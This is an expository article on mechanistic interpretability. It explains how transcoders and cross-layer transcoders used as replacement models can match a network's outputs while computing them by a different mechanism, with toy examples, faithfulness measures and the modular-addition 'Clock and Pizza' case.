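# Keeping interpretable replacement models true to the original network's mechanism

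## What a replacement model is and what it means to keep the mechanism

A replacement model is a more readable model, or set of layers, that stands in for all or part of an original neural network. Replacement models are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their answers. Researchers train the replacement to behave like the original, analyze it, and use what they find to make claims about the original. Those claims hold only if both models work in the same way, which similar behavior doesn't guarantee. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement computes its outputs by the same internal steps as the original. Anchoring is any constraint, beyond matching outputs, that ties a replacement to the original's weights or internal computation.

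### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results of the calculation are called activations, and they change with each input.

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, then converts them into a probability for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the list at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting list and the outputs of all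 earlier layers.

Each block has two layers. The attention layer moves information from one token position to another. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. If $x$ is the stream as it enters a block, then

$$x' = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

Inside the MLP layer sit the neurons. A first weight matrix multiplies the stream and yields one number per neuron. A simple function $\sigma$ then turns that number into the neuron's activation; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A second matrix gives each neuron a direction that it adds to the stream, in proportion to how active it is. Leaving out some constants,

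$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_\text{out}\,\sigma(W_\text{in}x).$$

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose a small research model with four blocks, a residual stream of 768 numbers, 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer and about 67 million weights. Commercial models are far larger.

### Why researchers fit a stand-in

Writing down what each neuron responds to explains some neurons, but many respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction and store more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions. This is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that when one concept is active, others look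 slightly active too. If concepts are rare, two of them seldom occur together, and a function like ReLU can filter out the small errors.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five concepts in only two dimensions. The networks kept just the two most important concepts when all five were common, but stored more than two, with some overlap, when the concepts were rare. These results led to the hypothesis that a real network noisily imitates a much larger one in which every neuron has a single meaning, though Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far toy results generalise. If the hypothesis is right, fitting a wider and sparser layer to the original network is a way to recover that larger network.

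Newer evidence somewhat weakens the motive for replacement models. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of the learned units meant to replace it. In the later layers of the models they studied, roughly half of the activity in the replacement layers came from units that closely copy a single neuron. Neurons did worse when the test included weaker activations, and they missed very specific patterns. In a set of two-word phrases, 75.6% had a replacement unit that fired on the phrase, while almost none had a neuron that did. So a replacement can add something, but less than researchers assumed a few years ago, and whether the original network uses the added units is a separate question.

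### The transcoder

The most common stand-in is the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active layer trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by two equations:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_\text{enc}x + b_\text{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_\text{dec}z + b_\text{dec}.$$

The form is that of an ordinary MLP layer. What differs is the width, usually many times that of the residual stream, and the training loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

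$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises wrong outputs. The second sums the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each unit is a feature that reads from an encoder direction (its row of $W_\text{enc}$) and writes to a decoder direction (its column of $W_\text{dec}$). In the first MLP layer of the small language model GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues examined a feature that responds to tokens such as "kowski" and "chenko", the endings of Polish and other European surnames.

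A replacement model makes the connections between layers easier to study. The direct effect of an early feature on a later one at the same token position is the early feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. That dot product depends only on the weights, so a researcher can find how strongly two features connect without running any text through the model. The original MLP layers have no such fixed connection strength, because the effect of one layer on the next changes with the input.

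If a transcoder takes the place of every MLP layer and the attention layers stay as they are, the result is a replacement for the whole network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built theirs from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the outputs of all later MLP layers as well as their own:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_\text{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

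where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the prediction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$. For an 18-layer model, the largest such replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts.

Some replacement models are built without transcoders. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained whole transformers in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also made a first attempt to use such a model as a stand-in for an ordinary dense one.

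### How to measure the match

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the replacement's numbers and the original's. Its size depends on how large the layer's outputs happen to be, so researchers usually divide by the spread of those outputs. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y-\bar y\rVert^2}.$$

Here $y$ is the original's output, $\hat y$ the replacement's and $\bar y$ the average output. An error of zero means a perfect copy, and an error of one means the replacement does no better than always giving the average. A low error means little without L0, the number of units active on a given input or, for weights, the number that are not zero. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5% with an average L0 of 88, out of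 10 million features. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7% with an average L0 of 235, out of 30 million features.

An error inside a layer matters for behaviour only if it changes the model's predictions. Cross-entropy loss measures predictions against real text by averaging $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Bushnaq and colleagues' small model has a loss of 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in fifteen for the right token. Their rewritten version has a loss between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on how much of it they switch off. A loss of 3.02 corresponds to about one in twenty.

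KL divergence compares the replacement with the original instead of with the text:

$$D_\text{KL}(p_\text{orig}\,\Vert\,p_\text{repl}) = \sum_i p_\text{orig}(i)\,\log\frac{p_\text{orig}(i)}{p_\text{repl}(i)}.$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions. Suppose there are only two possible words. The original gives the right word a probability of 0.8 in one sentence and 0.2 in another, and the replacement does the reverse. Both have an average cross-entropy of 0.92, but the KL divergence between them is 0.83 in each sentence, when it would be zero if their predictions matched. Some papers also report top-1 agreement, a cruder measure of how often both models rank the same token first.

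A replacement model can also do well on layer error and poorly on KL divergence, or the reverse. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that dropping one term from the training loss of the replacement layers left the error in the internal states very low but raised KL divergence, most of all when the replacement took over the final layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw the opposite pattern when they kept only the most active neurons of an MLP layer and passed the result through one small trained correction. This gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders did but a much higher fraction of variance unexplained. Evidently, some of what a transcoder gets right about a layer's output makes little difference to what the model predicts.

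The last two measures test the model's internals. Ablation means switching off part of a model, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what depends on it. Gao and colleagues ablate everything outside a small group of units to see whether the group is enough for a task, then ablate the group itself to see whether the model can do the task without it.

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that says how each output of a layer responds to a small change in each input. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, $y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2)$. Let the replacement have a single unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and writes half of the result to each output. On the input $(1,1)$ both layers give exactly $(1,1)$. Their Jacobians at that point are

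$$J_\text{orig}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\text{repl}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first output depends only on the first input in the original, but equally on both inputs in the replacement. Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians flattened into vectors, is about 0.71 here, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. If the training data contained only inputs with $x_1=x_2$, this replacement would have zero error and would look simpler, with one active unit instead of two. But on the input $(1,0)$, the original gives $(1,0)$ and the replacement gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

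### Why equal outputs leave the mechanism open

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting. One program sorts a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item. Another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Both programs return the same sorted list for any given input, so a table of inputs and outputs, however long, cannot show which program produced it.

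Olah thinks interpretability researchers took on this problem without noticing. Before transcoders, the usual tool was the sparse autoencoder. It has the same two equations as a transcoder, but it has to reproduce its own input, $\text{SAE}(x)\approx x$, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's output, $\text{TC}(x)\approx\text{MLP}(x)$. An autoencoder therefore models representation. It redescribes activations in more readable terms while the original layer still does the computing. The description may be clumsy and may not help explain the next step, but it won't misrepresent how that step works. A transcoder models computation, because it does the layer's job itself. Even if each of its features has one clear meaning and its error is low on the training data, it can compute the answer differently from the original layer, and so may give different results on unfamiliar inputs.

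A transcoder has to give the right output at each layer, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the original network's. Olah compares this to two sorting programs, which would very likely be the same program if their memory contents matched after every step, but then constructs small cases in which the transcoder diverges anyway. Ameisen and colleagues say that even zero error on the training data would not guarantee that their replacement model uses the same mechanism. When they study a single prompt, they add a correction that makes the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly, but they note that this does not guarantee the same mechanism either.

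Papers sometimes infer more from output agreement than it can support. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time, and concludes that the replacement's quality cannot explain why a certain circuit was missing. High agreement makes a gross failure of the replacement less likely, but a replacement that produced the same tokens through a different mechanism could lack the circuit and match just as often.

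A better check is to intervene on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likens a replacement model to a model organism in biology, where conclusions about another animal need separate support. The paper also discusses an intervention of this kind, in which researchers found a "Texas" feature in a transcoder, suppressed it and put a "California" feature in its place. The original model then answered "Sacramento". Because this tests the transcoder's features on the original model, a bad replacement would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

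Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a transcoder has a different functional form from the network it describes. Even a good account in terms of features is hard to trace back to the network's weights, which makes it hard to edit the weights with a predictable result or to foresee what the network will do on a new kind of text. Researchers also differ on what should count as the same mechanism, and "the same internal steps" is loose enough to cover several criteria. Some test whether both models respond alike to perturbations, and others test whether unneeded parts can be removed in any combination. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for a proven bound on the error across a neighbourhood of inputs.

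### Ways to anchor a replacement

In the table, $f$ is the original with weights $W$, $g$ is a replacement with its own weights $\theta$, and $D$ is a measure of difference such as squared error or KL divergence. The mask $m$ holds numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

| Option | Formula | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Match outputs only | make $D(f(x;W),\,g(x;\theta))$ small | Nothing inside the part that $g$ replaces |
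| Add a penalty on other differences | make $D(f,g)+\lambda\lVert J_f-J_g\rVert^2$ small | Nothing exactly; derivatives or internal states stay close |
| Keep the weights and learn a mask | $W' = m\odot W$ | The original weights; training sets only how far each stays on |
| Write the weights as a sum of parts | $W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta$ | The total, which always equals $W$ |
| Start at $W$ and restrict the change | $W' = W+m\odot\Delta W$ | The starting point, and every weight where $m=0$ |

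A transcoder trained with the standard loss, applied one layer at a time, belongs in the first row. Olah proposed the Jacobian penalty in the second row. Gao and colleagues instead penalise differences in internal states using bridges, which are trained maps that convert a dense model's activations into a sparse model's and back.

The other three rows work on the original weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze a trained network and learned which of its weights a given task needs. In the parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues, each part $u_c v_c^\top$ is the product of one column and one row, and $\Delta$ is the remainder, so the parts and $\Delta$ sum exactly to the original weights. The last formula comes from *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026), which has a different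 aim and uses the formula to confine a newly trained behaviour to a few weights. Setting the whole mask to zero restores the original model exactly. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also starts from a trained model and makes its attention sparser while keeping the original loss.

However, weights are an imperfect guide to mechanism. As Olah notes, one can reorder a layer's neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing the computation. A rule that forbids such changes therefore excludes some faithful replacements. Masking frozen weights doesn't guarantee that the network keeps its original computation either. Csordás and colleagues allowed only zeros and ones in their masks, because free values could rescale the weights and so change the network's function. The softer mask in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025)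 keeps each weight between zero and its original value, so training can't amplify a weight or flip its sign, but it can still change the balance between weights.

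## How a replacement reaches the same loss by a different mechanism

A transcoder's training loss combines an output error and a sparsity penalty, and neither depends on how the original layer computes its outputs. If two mechanisms have the same error, training favours the sparser one, even if the original network uses the other. To show that this has happened, a researcher has to know the original mechanism in advance, so the clearest cases come from networks small enough to write down by hand, and the evidence from language models is less direct.

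### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah's toy model of August 2025 is the simplest case. The original is a single layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU neurons per input do this exactly:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each input in the training data is nonzero with a probability called the density. Nonzero inputs take random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the original network's mechanism almost perfectly. Nearly every feature reads one input, with one sign, and writes to the matching output.

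Olah then changed the data so that a fixed fraction of the examples were all the same point,

$$p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots).$$

The transcoder now learns an extra feature that contributes $p\cdot\text{ReLU}(s\,p\cdot x - b)$ to the output, where $s$ and $b$ are constants set in training. The feature fires on $p$ and writes $p$. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. Language models probably do memorise some training examples, and for those a datapoint feature would describe the model accurately. But the absolute-value layer treats $p$ like any other input, so here only the transcoder has memorised it.

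With $s=1$ and $b=2$, the dot product $p\cdot x$ is 3 at $p$, so the unit's activation is 1 and it writes $(1,1,1,0,\dots)$. This output is correct, but it uses one active unit where the original's mechanism needs three. If the first input rises slightly, to $(1.1,1,1,0,\dots)$, the first three outputs should be $(1.1,1,1)$. The unit's activation is now 1.1, so it returns $(1.1,1.1,1.1)$, and the change in one input affects all three outputs. In the first three dimensions, the original's Jacobian at $p$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the unit's has ones everywhere, which gives a Jacobian alignment of about 0.58.

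Random data would hardly ever reveal the difference, because the unit activates only when the first three inputs add up to more than 2. All three must be nonzero for that to happen, and even then, random values between −1 and 1 add up to more than 2 only one time in 48. At a density of 0.1, about one random example in 48,000 activates the unit.

Memorising $p$ also distorts the ordinary features. Olah examined a transcoder trained with $p$ in 5% of the examples, barely enough to make memorisation worthwhile. It still had features for the three inputs involved, but their directions had rotated so that they did not activate on $p$. A unit computing $\text{ReLU}(x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3)$ would behave like this. It gives 1 on $(1,0,0)$, as it should, and 0 on $p$, where the datapoint feature takes over. But on $(1,1,0)$ it gives ½, while the original gives 1. Such a feature looks normal whenever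 the other two inputs are zero, which is most of the time in sparse data.

To find out when datapoint features form, Olah varied both the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and scored each feature $f$ by

$$m(f,p)=\text{ReLU}\Big(y_f(p)\cdot\hat p-\max_{j\le 3}\,y_f(p)\cdot e_j\Big).$$

Here $y_f(p)$ is what the feature writes at $p$, $\hat p$ is $p$ scaled to length one, and $e_j$ is the direction of output $j$. A unit that writes $(1,1,1)$ scores $\sqrt3-1$, about 0.73, and one that writes $(1,0,0)$ scores zero. The sum of these scores depended on the product of repetition and sparsity pressure.

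That result is unsurprising given the loss function. Each time $p$ appears, the datapoint feature reduces the number of active units by two, so it lowers the average penalty by twice the penalty per active unit times the share of repeated examples. Doubling the share while halving the penalty per unit, or the reverse, leaves this reduction unchanged. If either is zero, memorising $p$ doesn't lower the penalty.

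Olah describes the results as very preliminary and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. They are still enough to prove that a transcoder can be unfaithful, because everything about the original layer is known. In this example, also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian removed the datapoint feature.

The evidence from real transcoders is only circumstantial. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLP layers in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Most of the agreement came from features that copy a single neuron. The remaining features helped with reconstruction, but their Jacobians matched poorly, and they varied more between training runs. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons matched the layer's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did. We would expect these results if many features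 lower the loss without describing the layer. However, Olah expects superposition to blur the Jacobian somewhat, so a poor match suggests a different mechanism but doesn't prove it.

### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

An ordinary transcoder can only go wrong inside the layer it replaces, but a cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to do so because its features also write to later layers. Ameisen and colleagues chose this design because it greatly simplifies the circuits they find. When several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, one cross-layer feature can represent the whole chain.

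The difficulty is that a chain of this kind can look like a computation in several steps, where a later layer takes an earlier layer's result and makes something new from it. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network that really does have two steps. It computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\ \text{AND}\ (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

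where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false. The network has two MLP layers, no attention, and weights that the researchers set by hand. Four neurons make up the first layer:

$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, then $e=1+1-1=1$; otherwise $e$ is 0. The neuron $f$ detects when $b$ is true and $a$ is false, and $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron, $i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

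Lange and colleagues recorded the activations for all 16 possible inputs and trained a cross-layer transcoder on them, with 32 features in each layer. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each recognise one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and write the correct values for both layers. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. The replacement is a lookup table that recognises the input and writes out stored answers, without computing $i$ from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

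The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders (one ordinary transcoder for each layer) on the same activations. These were perfect too, but they kept both steps. The second-layer features read only from the directions of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and fired only when the expression was true.

These two replacements give the same outputs on all 16 inputs, but an intervention can tell them apart. Let $a$ and $c$ be true and $b$ and $d$ false. Then $e$ and $g$ are both 1, and $i=\text{ReLU}(2-1)=1$. If $e$ is deleted from the residual stream between the two layers, the original network gives $i=\text{ReLU}(1-1)=0$. In the cross-layer replacement, $i$ stays at 1 because a first-layer feature has already written it, provided that no second-layer feature activates. Lange and colleagues point out that cutting the connection between the layers breaks the original network. Someone relying on the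 cross-layer circuit would have predicted no effect.

### Why extra decoders cost almost nothing

The incentive for this shortcut lies in the sparsity penalty. The version that Ameisen and colleagues use is

$$L_\text{sparsity}=\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $a_i^\ell$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is a single long vector made by joining all of that feature's decoder vectors end to end. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so that the penalty comes close to counting active features. The constant $c$ sets how quickly it levels off.

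If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt N$. Writing to 16 layers therefore multiplies the quantity inside the tanh by 4. Using 16 separate features, one per layer, would multiply the whole penalty by 16. Lange and colleagues attribute the shortcut mainly to this square root.

The tanh further reduces the penalty for extra decoders. If the quantity inside it is 2 for a feature with one decoder, the penalty is $0.964\lambda$. A second decoder of the same length raises the quantity to 2.83 and the penalty to $0.993\lambda$, an increase of about $0.03\lambda$. Activating a new feature at the later layer would add another $0.964\lambda$, more than thirty times as much. Some cross-layer transcoders use TopK, which has no such penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Extra decoders don't count towards that number.

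In depth collapse, the replacement represents a computation of many steps as one of few. A shallow network usually needs far more units than a deep one to compute the same thing, which ought to discourage such shortcuts. Lange and colleagues accept this in principle, but they point out that the transcoder already needs its early features to reconstruct the early layers, so giving those features further decoders adds little to the penalty. The penalty also applies only to features that are active on a given input, so it stays small for a lookup table that needs a great many features in total but only one or two at a time.

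### Signs of depth collapse in language models

If this reasoning holds for language models, cross-layer transcoders should have more active features in early layers than per-layer transcoders do. Lange and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by training both kinds on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer and an average L0 of roughly 12 to 15. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while L0 was similar across layers in the per-layer transcoders. Since the training was otherwise matched, the difference must come from letting features write across layers. But the skew doesn't prove that the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful, because a feature that the model computes early and then carries forward belongs in an early layer.

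A second test used attribution graphs, which map how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output on one prompt. The test ran Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, a mix of memorised passages, hand-written examples and sentences from the web. All layers contributed comparably to the most likely next token with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This result is more dramatic than the one from GPT-2 but less controlled, because the researchers took both replacements from other projects, and differences in training may account for part of the gap.

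Perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues also suggest that a replacement can miss intermediate steps. When they changed a feature, their cross-layer replacement predicted the effects a few layers later reasonably well, but it was much less accurate for effects many layers later. Missing steps would produce this pattern, but so would small errors that build up from layer to layer.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from a group that was trying to improve cross-layer transcoders, not looking for unfaithfulness. Their transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, activates exactly 360 features per token, and training decides how many go to each layer. Most of the layers from 10 to 22, which are hard to reconstruct, received 12 to 14 features each, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, so the allocation wasn't simply skewed towards the early layers. At both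 ends of the model, however, the allocation didn't match how hard the layers are to reconstruct. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although its outputs are easy to reconstruct, while the final layer received 0.9.

Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as Lange and colleagues. Early features can write to all later layers with little added penalty, and they partly reconstruct the outputs of the last layers. This trade-off is sensible for most purposes. Compared with a fixed ten features per layer, it lowered the average fraction of variance unexplained from 27.64% to 27.07%, and only the last nine layers got worse. It also improved the completeness of the attribution graphs, which is the share of each graph that runs through features rather than reconstruction error. But a graph that skips steps can also be very complete, so the improvement is not evidence against depth collapse.

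Lange and colleagues' most detailed example concerns the MIT licence, a short legal text that accompanies much free software. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Using per-layer transcoders, the researchers found two groups of late features behind this prediction. One promotes words related to selling, and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they raise the probability of "sell" to almost 100%.

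The verb features are not specific to the licence. Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls without them. The features fired in the expected place in 11 of the 20 prompts and in none of the controls. Steering the features in the negative direction made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and the same intervention had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up.

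They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder. Its late features for the licence connected mainly to features in the first two layers, which respond to particular tokens or fire on almost everything. The two replacements therefore lead to different accounts of the same prediction. In the per-layer account, the model applies its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small correction for this text, while in the cross-layer account it looks up a memorised passage. The difference matters for predicting what the model does when the wording changes.

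The steering results favour the per-layer account but don't prove it. Lange and colleagues concede that the model may use a lookup table here, in which case the intermediate structure exists only in the per-layer transcoders. Olah's datapoint feature shows that an ordinary transcoder can also introduce structure that the original model lacks. The Boolean network has only 16 inputs, and a lookup table might be too large to learn in a model with vastly more. The study also left out attention layers, where replacements may fail in other ways.

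### Objections and a proposed fix

One reader of the study wanted to see the toy replacement give wrong outputs on unfamiliar data, such as input values other than +1 and −1. Georg Lange thought the test worth doing, and said it might be related to the unexplained failure of cross-layer transcoders on memorised sequences, which ought to be the easiest. But Lange considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct behaviour on unfamiliar data. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no input would distinguish them. The reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only to the extent that it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar data.

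The disagreement makes little practical difference in the Boolean network because deleting $e$ between the layers distinguishes the two models. The deletion creates a combination of values that none of the 16 inputs produces, and the models respond to it differently. The disagreement would matter for two mechanisms that no input or comparable intervention could distinguish.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer can do the whole Boolean task, and asked whether it matters that the replacement does so. This reader also suspected that the licence example shows only one missed feature. Lange answered that a one-step account of a two-step network can't be faithful, however good its outputs, because the transcoder is meant to show how the original solved the task. Lange also said that the sparsity penalty encourages exactly this kind of missed feature, and that more case studies were on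 the way. The argument about incentives is convincing, but we can't tell from it or from one licence text how often such omissions occur in practice.

Lange and colleagues also proposed fixing this by summing the lengths of a feature's decoders across layers instead of taking the length of the joined vector, so that $N$ equal decoders count as $N$ rather than $\sqrt N$. Jakob Hansen had tried this while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and had seen little difference in how L0 was spread across layers. The decoder lengths varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh.

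The result may be disappointing because the tanh levels off. In the earlier example, adding the lengths gives 4 inside the tanh, compared with 2.83 for the joined vector. The second decoder then adds 0.035 to the penalty instead of 0.029, which is still far less than a new feature would add. If this is the reason, the fix needs a penalty that doesn't level off, or a separate penalty on decoder lengths like the one Hansen suggests.

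### An older case: addition on a circle

Interpretability researchers knew before transcoders that equally accurate networks may compute their outputs in different ways. The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some of the networks used an algorithm described in earlier work, and others used a new one.

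Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w=2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets the order of the points around the circle. The Clock algorithm then adds the two angles, using identities such as

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb.$$

It gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. Computing this score requires multiplying one input by the other, which attention can do.

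The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint is

$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big),$$

so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The network works out which line it is by taking absolute values, which ReLU neurons do easily, and the score for $c$ comes to approximately

$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

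The additional factor is a weakness because when two numbers lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which doesn't determine their sum. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of $k$.

Zhong and colleagues measured one network of each kind in detail:

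| | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Learned | Constant |
| Operation needed | Multiplication | Absolute value |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |
| Gradient symmetry | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Gradient symmetry is the cosine similarity between the score's derivatives with respect to the two input points. Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on $a-b$. When the researchers isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

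They also trained networks with attention somewhere between constant and fully learned. Those with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza and those with strong attention the Clock, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the others used lines or more complicated curves.

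Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons narrows down the answer in its own repeating pattern, and the network combines the patterns. For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded two of the networks from 2023 and examined the values that enter the neurons of the MLP layer. In both networks these values form a flat disc, the pattern of midpoints that the Pizza algorithm would produce. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't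 arise in practice.

The 2023 result is therefore no longer a clear example of two unrelated algorithms, but it still shows that accuracy reveals little about how a network works internally. Even in the newer study, the networks with learned and with constant attention are very similar but not identical. Their shared geometry at one point in the network doesn't account for the difference in gradient symmetry, which is 33% in one and 99% in the other. Whether they have the same mechanism depends on how abstractly one describes it.

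Even a single network can fit many descriptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes a small MLP trained to compute XOR and enumerates every part that still gives the right answers on its own, along with the ways to interpret each part as a circuit of logic gates. It finds more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. A replacement that only copies a network's outputs therefore has a lot of room to compute them by a different mechanism.

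### The conditions these cases share

In both transcoder examples, the replacement had spare capacity. The Boolean transcoder had 32 features in each layer and only 16 inputs, so it could have a feature for every input that mattered. The absolute-value transcoder needed only one more unit than the faithful solution. Capacity can mislead researchers even if they never train new weights, because they can prune a large enough frozen network down to circuits that solve nonsense tasks.

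Spare capacity in a transcoder does harm only if training rewards its use. Training rewards sparsity, so it favors a different mechanism only if that mechanism is sparser than the original. In Olah's model without the repeated point, the original mechanism was also the sparsest, and the transcoder found it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a related case, a language model built so that each MLP output is the sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder recovered these vectors better than a sparse autoencoder did, with an average cosine similarity about 53% higher. That model's computation is already sparse, so a shortcut has less room to be sparser. Ordinary language models have dense MLP layers, so a sparse replacement has to depart from them in some way.

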